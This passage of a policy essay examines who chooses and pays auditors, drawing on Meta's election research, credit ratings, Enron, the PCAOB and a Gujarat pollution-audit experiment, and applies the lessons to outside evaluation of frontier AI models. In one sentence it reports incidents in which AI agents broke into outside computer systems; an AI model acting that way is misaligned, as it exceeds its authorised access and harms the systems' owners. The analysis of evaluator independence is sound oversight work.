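Wagner sat through 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in total, and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but should not serve as a model for future research, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

A dispute over network data shows what he meant. The academics on one paper wanted data on who followed whom, which Meta did not provide. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of them said it was a pity they hadn't had the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done something with network data after all. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. He could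 not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, and the academics were in no better position to judge.

The order of publication could also be interpreted in two ways. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But this order meant that the first headlines about the project largely cleared Facebook.

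Scholars who control the text of a paper evidently do not control how the sponsor describes it to the press. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said the findings added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought this went beyond what the papers showed. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers were out, and held it back only when Stroud and Tucker objected.

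The academics answered that they had had the final say over the conclusions, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Wagner agreed that they could not have done the studies without Meta. But Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that people involved in the project stressed its value but warned against repeating the arrangement. Tucker has since welcomed a method for testing changes to people's feeds without the platform's cooperation, which he and Allen discuss in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. They note that platforms rarely agree to take part in experiments and that later changes to a platform can make old findings obsolete.

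### A control group that changed

That second problem had already affected the election study. The chronological feed experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Its control group used Facebook's ordinary algorithm, which the company changed during the experiment. Around the election, Facebook made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading.

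The original paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) tested that interpretation with the link dataset Facebook had created for Social Science One. It found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021.

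A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. But the drop began on November 3, more than a third of the way through, so a gap of about 32 percent is more plausible, still in the algorithm's favor.

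The calculation cannot be exact because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also compared data over time instead of running their own experiment, and a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden part of the drop. They suggested that some of the study's other results might not hold in normal times either.

The original research team stood by its conclusions, replying that it had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said that it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much.

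*Science* ran an editorial alongside the criticism, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the paper needed no correction, but that another election was coming and people would cite the paper.

Meta had an urgent reason to change the feed, and there is no sign that it did so to influence the study. But preregistration bound only the researchers, so Meta remained free to make changes. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows when outsiders are testing its product could improve it for the test and change it back afterwards. Even an honest company can spoil a test by accident if it doesn't have to log its changes.

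### The Oversight Board's trust

King and Persily had suggested that an independent trust might one day pass a company's money to scholars. Facebook set up an independent trust in 2019, but to fund the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Facebook put in $130 million at the start, and Meta promised another $150 million in 2022.

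Meta cannot take the money back, and trustees manage it, so the company cannot cut a board member's pay after an awkward ruling. The board's funding is therefore more secure than that of Wireless Technology Research in its early days, when the phone industry paid it month by month. The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on wider policy does not.

But Meta is the only sponsor. It chose the first trustees and co-chairs, and once the trust has spent its money, the board's future depends on whether Meta adds more. The board also relies on the company for much of its information. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before the company could remove them. Facebook had not mentioned the system when it asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump.

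## Who picks and pays the auditor: credit ratings, company accounts and factory pollution

Meta funded the Oversight Board with money it cannot take back, but a company that needs a credit rating, an audit of its accounts or a pollution test usually hires and pays the firm that does it. AI developers often hire and pay their evaluators too. Other industries have used this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, for decades, and in the Indian state of Gujarat economists ran a randomized experiment to test whether changing it would make auditors more honest.

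### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose a testing firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and finds a serious fault in the client's product. If the firm reports the fault, the client will go elsewhere. If it keeps quiet, the client will stay for three more years and bring in another $600,000 in profit. The firm sees a 2 percent chance that someone will discover the omission, which would cost it $10 million in fines and lost customers. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore $200,000, leaving the firm with an expected gain of $400,000.

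More generally, a lenient report pays when

B > p × L

where B is the profit from repeat business that depends on the report, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss that follows.

Regulators usually try to raise p or L, which here would mean raising the chance of detection above 6 percent or the loss above $30 million. They could also reduce B. If an outside body assigned the testing firm to the client and paid the firm a fixed fee, the report would no longer affect the firm's income, and even a 2 percent risk of detection would make leniency unprofitable. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $200,000 to be worth taking, or $2 million if the chance of detection were 20 percent.

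Real markets are more complicated than this. A firm with a name for leniency attracts new clients, so B may be much larger than one client's fees. The firm can also save money by skipping tests when everyone knows the result in advance. But a report from a firm with no reputation for honesty is of little use to readers. Reputation should have worked best as a safeguard in credit rating, where a few old firms dominated the business and investors had to trust them.

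### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the top grade. Investors once paid for ratings, but since the 1970s the issuer (the borrower or the bank that sells the debt) has usually paid.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of the rating agencies' growth came from rating securities that banks built out of mortgages. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, hear what grade each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. A strict agency might do the preliminary work and earn little for it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress to investigate the crash, reported that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

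That figure doesn't show why the ratings were so bad. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake that many investors made with their own money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarizes two 2011 studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the fees. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had better information than its ratings reflected.

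Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The issuer-paid agency's ratings were more lenient relative to the other's when it plausibly had more business at stake (a larger B in the example). An investor-paid agency may have its own biases, perhaps towards pessimism, but that would not easily explain why the gap grew with the issuer-paid agency's potential fees.

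The reforms mostly did not change B. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront for ratings. An agency could then collect a fee even if the issuer disliked the rating, but the issuer still chose which agency to approach for its next deal. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had voted to go much further and create a board that would assign an agency to each new security of the kind that had failed. The final law instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not set up the board.

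### Enron and its auditor

Companies that sell shares to the public must have an accounting firm check their accounts. Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, after investors learned that it had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its finance chief ran some of the partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts.

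In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. If the auditors had refused to approve Enron's accounts, they would have risked losing both fees. When the SEC began asking questions, Andersen employees shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

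Andersen therefore suffered about the largest loss a firm can, and the prospect of that loss had not been enough to deter it. The partners may have thought they were unlikely to be found out. The incentives inside the firm may also have been lopsided, since the people who ran the Enron account gained most from keeping it, while the loss fell on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked on it.

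### A compulsory fee and a public inspector

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit with public powers. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, sets the standards for audits, inspects the firms and their work, and can investigate and fine them. The SEC appoints the board's members and must approve its budget.

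A compulsory annual fee funds the board. For 2026 the fee totals $306.0 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*. No company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection, and the accounting firms the board inspects do not pay the fee.

The act also banned auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. This addressed part of the problem at Enron, which had paid its auditor more for other work than for the audit.

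But the company still chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from managers to a committee of outside directors, and it requires the partner in charge to step aside after five years, though the audit firm can stay for decades. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reforms raised the chance of detection and reduced the profit from pleasing a client, but an auditor can still lose the client by being strict.

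### The board in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have ended the board's funding and moved its work to the SEC. A month later the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this was a change of policy and so needed 60 votes, as Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports. The board survived, but early in 2026 the SEC removed four of its five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

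The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million in 2026. The board planned to cut 47 of 864 positions and reduce the chair's salary by 52 percent (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). SEC chair Paul Atkins called his agency's oversight "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms, and described the budget as a significant part of that oversight (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). The board has since approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

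The rules are getting lighter too. In 2024 the board adopted a new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their own work. It later proposed to rescind parts of it, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted to ease the standard in September 2026 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

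Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thinks this could let the board inspect more audits, but the board would also be relying on firms to report their own weaknesses. Its new five-year plan directs enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That makes sense for a smaller staff, but it may reduce the risk of enforcement for an auditor whose leniency has not yet cost anyone money.

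In August the board published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The board sets the standards, picks the audits to inspect and grades them, so its results alone cannot show whether audits improved or grading became more lenient. That month it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

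This shows that a compulsory fee protects the board from the companies that pay the fee but not from the SEC, which approves the amount and can dismiss the board's members. It does not prove that the accounting firms have captured the board, and a new government is entitled to want lighter regulation. The Health Effects Institute is similarly exposed to EPA budget cuts, but it has a second sponsor that the EPA does not control.

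### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution regulator.

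The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. They had to be recertified every two years, could lose their licence for a false report, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Gujarat therefore already had the compulsory rotation that Congress rejected for American companies. Still, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were very likely not taking all the measurements.

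Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for this type of audit, most of them textile plants. They randomly put 233 into a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules as a control group. The treatment had four parts:

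- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
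- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some control factories, which let the researchers measure actual pollution under both systems. The first two rows of the table show the results for particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the last row shows the results for all the pollutants.

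| | Control factories | Treatment factories |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of the factories met the particle limit, but 59 percent of the back-checks found emissions above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, and they seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking oddly low. Factories that kept their emissions just within the law would produce a similar cluster, but the back-checks would then have found it too.

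The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but treatment auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found. The improvement did not come from hiring better people, since firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied.

### Whether the factories became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves. They included factories that had never filed an audit report, because about 30 percent of the required reports in each group were missing and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file.

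Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the treatment group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control factories also contributed to the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

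The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These factories probably responded most to honest audits because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50 percent.

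Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but these figures are rough and leave out some of the cost of cleaning up. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might have found ways to collude with the colleges if it had run longer.

### Which part did the work

Nobody can say how much each part of the treatment contributed, because every treatment factory got randomly assigned auditors, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together. The sample was too small to test them separately. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and the pollution that treatment auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

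The parts probably depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, back-checks do little to discourage leniency, because lenient auditors still win business. Without checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee, or share it with the factory, and do no better work. Random assignment without an adequate fee leaves the auditor unable to afford the measurements. A government that adopted only the cheapest part could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

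In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. India's environment ministry has since issued national audit rules that provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The article lists auditors' independence and credible enforcement among the tests of whether the rules will succeed.

### Back-checking an AI evaluation

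The Gujarat back-checks worked because a second team could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas with the same method. AI is easier to back-check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas factory smoke changes from day to day. The second team would need the same version, safeguards and software tools as the first. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting the evaluators examined, so a back-check on an updated model would prove little about the original report.

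The developer would have to supply all this, and might be tempted to make it look better first. Gujarat's factories knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could have run their filters harder on those days, so it mattered that the back-checks were unannounced. An AI evaluator would similarly need a way to confirm that the model it tests is the one customers use.

A greater difficulty is that pollution can be measured in milligrams per cubic metre, but there is no agreed unit for how much an AI model helps someone build a weapon. Testers also have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so a second team with more skill or time may succeed where an honest first team failed. Paying evaluators to match the back-check, as Gujarat paid its auditors, could then penalize the better team or encourage everyone to run the same unimaginative tests. Back-checks are better suited to narrower questions,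 such as whether the evaluators ran the tests they described and whether a fixed set of questions gives the same score twice.

Random assignment would also need changes for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do much the same job in three days a year. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complicated. Longer assignments would suit AI, where developers have given evaluators very little time, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

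Paying evaluators from a central pool could, in principle, also stop AI developers from rewarding lenient ones. But the researchers raised the money for Gujarat's pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the factories would have paid into it. The regulator there could also shut factories down, and factories with little to fear from it did not get noticeably cleaner.

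## Who evaluates frontier models in 2026, and on what terms

AI developers still choose most of their outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the experiment. The terms vary. A government agency may test a model at public expense, a nonprofit may work in the developer's offices on donated money, or a consulting firm may charge a fee. How much readers can rely on the result depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see and who decided what to publish.

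### Government testing

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models with developers' consent. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both.

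Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither loses a fee when a developer dislikes a report. But a developer that felt badly treated could give them less time with its next model, or no access at all.

President Trump created a second route to evaluation on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies may refuse. The order also tells federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to create a clearinghouse for information about security flaws. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with broader safety concerns secondary.

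The order gave no role to CAISI, even though CAISI already had agreements with developers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Commerce Department would not answer questions about the omission. The same newsletter carries a good argument for public testing, that developers have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". A company may exaggerate how dangerous its model is as well as how safe it is, and an agency without its own testers could not tell whether it had.

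Another weakness of the order is that the federal government will both write the benchmarks and test the models. Officials who designed a benchmark have a reason to defend it, and no separate body is responsible for noticing what it misses. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that private verifiers cannot credibly certify their own methods. The same problem arises with the US audit board. However, few people outside the testing teams know what a useful test of a frontier model looks like, so completely separating standard-setting from testing might produce standards that nobody can apply.

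The administration kept its framework for reviewing models confidential, so outsiders could not judge it for themselves. On September 9 a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), welcomed the administration's work on AI but objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to models. Even if the tests are good, outsiders will have trouble seeing the framework as fair when only the evaluators and the developers have read it.

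### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this access lets evaluators observe a model during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to the staff. An outsider who gets a finished model for a few days can do none of this, and cannot tell whether the company ignored an earlier warning.

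Accenture, a large consulting firm, was Anthropic's first named partner. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, about 30 times the Health Effects Institute's total income in its latest accounts.

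Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though it candidly said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

The fee may matter less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2025), the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to work with it. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore cost Accenture sales, a conflict of interest similar to the one Enron's auditor had.

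In its defence, Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of any one client, and Faculty may be far enough from the sales teams to ignore them. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, staff further from the business side did show better judgment, but investors still got the lenient rating.

The second group comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It has no contracts to sell Claude, so it has much less to lose than Accenture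 if it offends Anthropic.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no shares in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions. Whether Accenture does depends on how much dependence is disqualifying, which Anthropic decides. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is harder for an embedded team to achieve than expertise, because a second team could not easily go back over months of conversations and internal documents.

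Less is public about OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that OpenAI made the same kind of promise as Anthropic, including access before release, and that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of such evaluations.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | New models, on agreed terms | The agency, within the agreement |
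| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Close to an employee's | METR, after any redactions by Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Close to an employee's | No agreed standard |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | No settled system | Close to an employee's | No agreed standard |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not defined | Not defined |

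None of these evaluators can start work without the developer's consent. Kalkar and colleagues note that this is true whether the company invites the evaluators or hires them.

They also cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on a kind of dependence unrelated to fees. Evaluators and developers' staff often know one another, move in the same social circles and share ideas about which risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". Sharing an office will do little to reduce this dependence, which is difficult to avoid because the people best able to find flaws in frontier models have often built such models or worked with people who did.

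### What METR could publish

In October, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six independent evaluators were moving into Anthropic and that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. A few days later, EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Two reports that METR published on November 5 show how METR's right to publish and Anthropic's right to require redactions work together.

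In the first, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on the danger that AI systems might automate AI research. It had a private version of the report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is mild, but it concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, and Anthropic did not stop METR from making the disagreement public.

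The second report, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, was more heavily redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the "certain sensitive findings" in the press account. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

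METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was withheld, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

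The Health Effects Institute faced a similar problem in the Six Cities reanalysis, but its reviewers could see confidential data. When METR assessed Anthropic's work, Anthropic decided which evidence to withhold. Its reason is believable, since a rival could use such information. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and no outside referee checks whether it is the real one.

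### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. (xAI is part of SpaceX, which later statements list as the signatory.) Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among the six. The accord asks for four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

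- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

This resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts, including the committee of outside directors. Company auditors, however, work to public standards under an inspector who can punish them, and the accord provides neither. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and although Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set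 standards and best practices, so the firms under audit will have a large say in what the auditors look for.

Some signatories thought the pact was not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for later laws.

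The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes these terms from the White House statement.

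Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could meet its obligation by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that does no work until summer. There are also no penalties for missing the dates.

The auditors also arrive a month before the standards, which is a strange order. Because the standards are internal, an auditor may end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself in January. Even an honest audit of this kind can tell the public very little about the model. The auditor's job seems to have changed too. In September the outsider was to assess whether the controls worked, but under the December statement the auditor monitors "model safety", which requires different skills and considerably more access.

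*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is efficient, but it means the government will hear from the developers as a bloc. The accord has brought the government and the industry together without making them opponents.

### Auditors ask for rules

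Some of the firms that might do this work have complained that the accord gives them too much freedom. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that it doesn't define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could claim to have met the same commitment after audits of very different rigour. In one of her examples, a developer hires the firm that helped design its controls, gives it a narrow task and gets a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, and independent review of auditors' work.

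Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules from an auditor's perspective. It acknowledges that one motive is to protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Both arguments come from people who sell audits. Schellman provides accredited AI assessments, so a rule favouring accreditation would bring it customers and might shut out newer competitors, including nonprofits that know more about frontier models. But they may still be right. Careful auditors in Gujarat also seem to have lost business to cheaper ones, and an auditor who expected to profit from leniency would have little reason to ask for inspections.

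### State and federal laws

American legislators have begun to write some of the missing rules. Many of these are for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that the state licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86 percent of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if they slowed AI development. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' review of the laws and bills.

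| Law or bill | Status | What it asks of developers | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nothing; using an IVO is voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nothing; a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Not specified |
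| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers twice a year | Commerce Department |

California's law regulates evaluators but not developers. An organization that wants to be an IVO must be designated by 2028, which requires showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer that feared a strict IVO could choose not to hire one. Designation might still matter if customers or insurers insisted on it, as lenders once insisted on credit ratings, though credit ratings are not an entirely encouraging precedent.

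In Connecticut, a company whose system passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in a civil case. This might persuade companies to volunteer, but it also gives them more reason to look for the IVO most likely to pass them. Much will depend on how carefully the state picks its five IVOs. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence, which the state could withdraw from an IVO that lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

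Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo outside audits of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name an agency to approve them.

Much depends on what "financially independent" means. On a strict reading, an auditor that relies on a developer's fees is not independent of it, so somebody else would have to pay. On a looser reading, the phrase rules out shares, loans and side businesses but permits the fee, which is roughly how company audits work. The looser reading seems more likely unless Illinois finds another source of money. It might still exclude a firm with a large business selling the developer's products, but it would not stop the developer from replacing an auditor it considered too thorough.

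The federal proposals would give CAISI a central role again. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license the IVOs. It would also override some state AI laws, so a weak federal system could replace stronger state rules.

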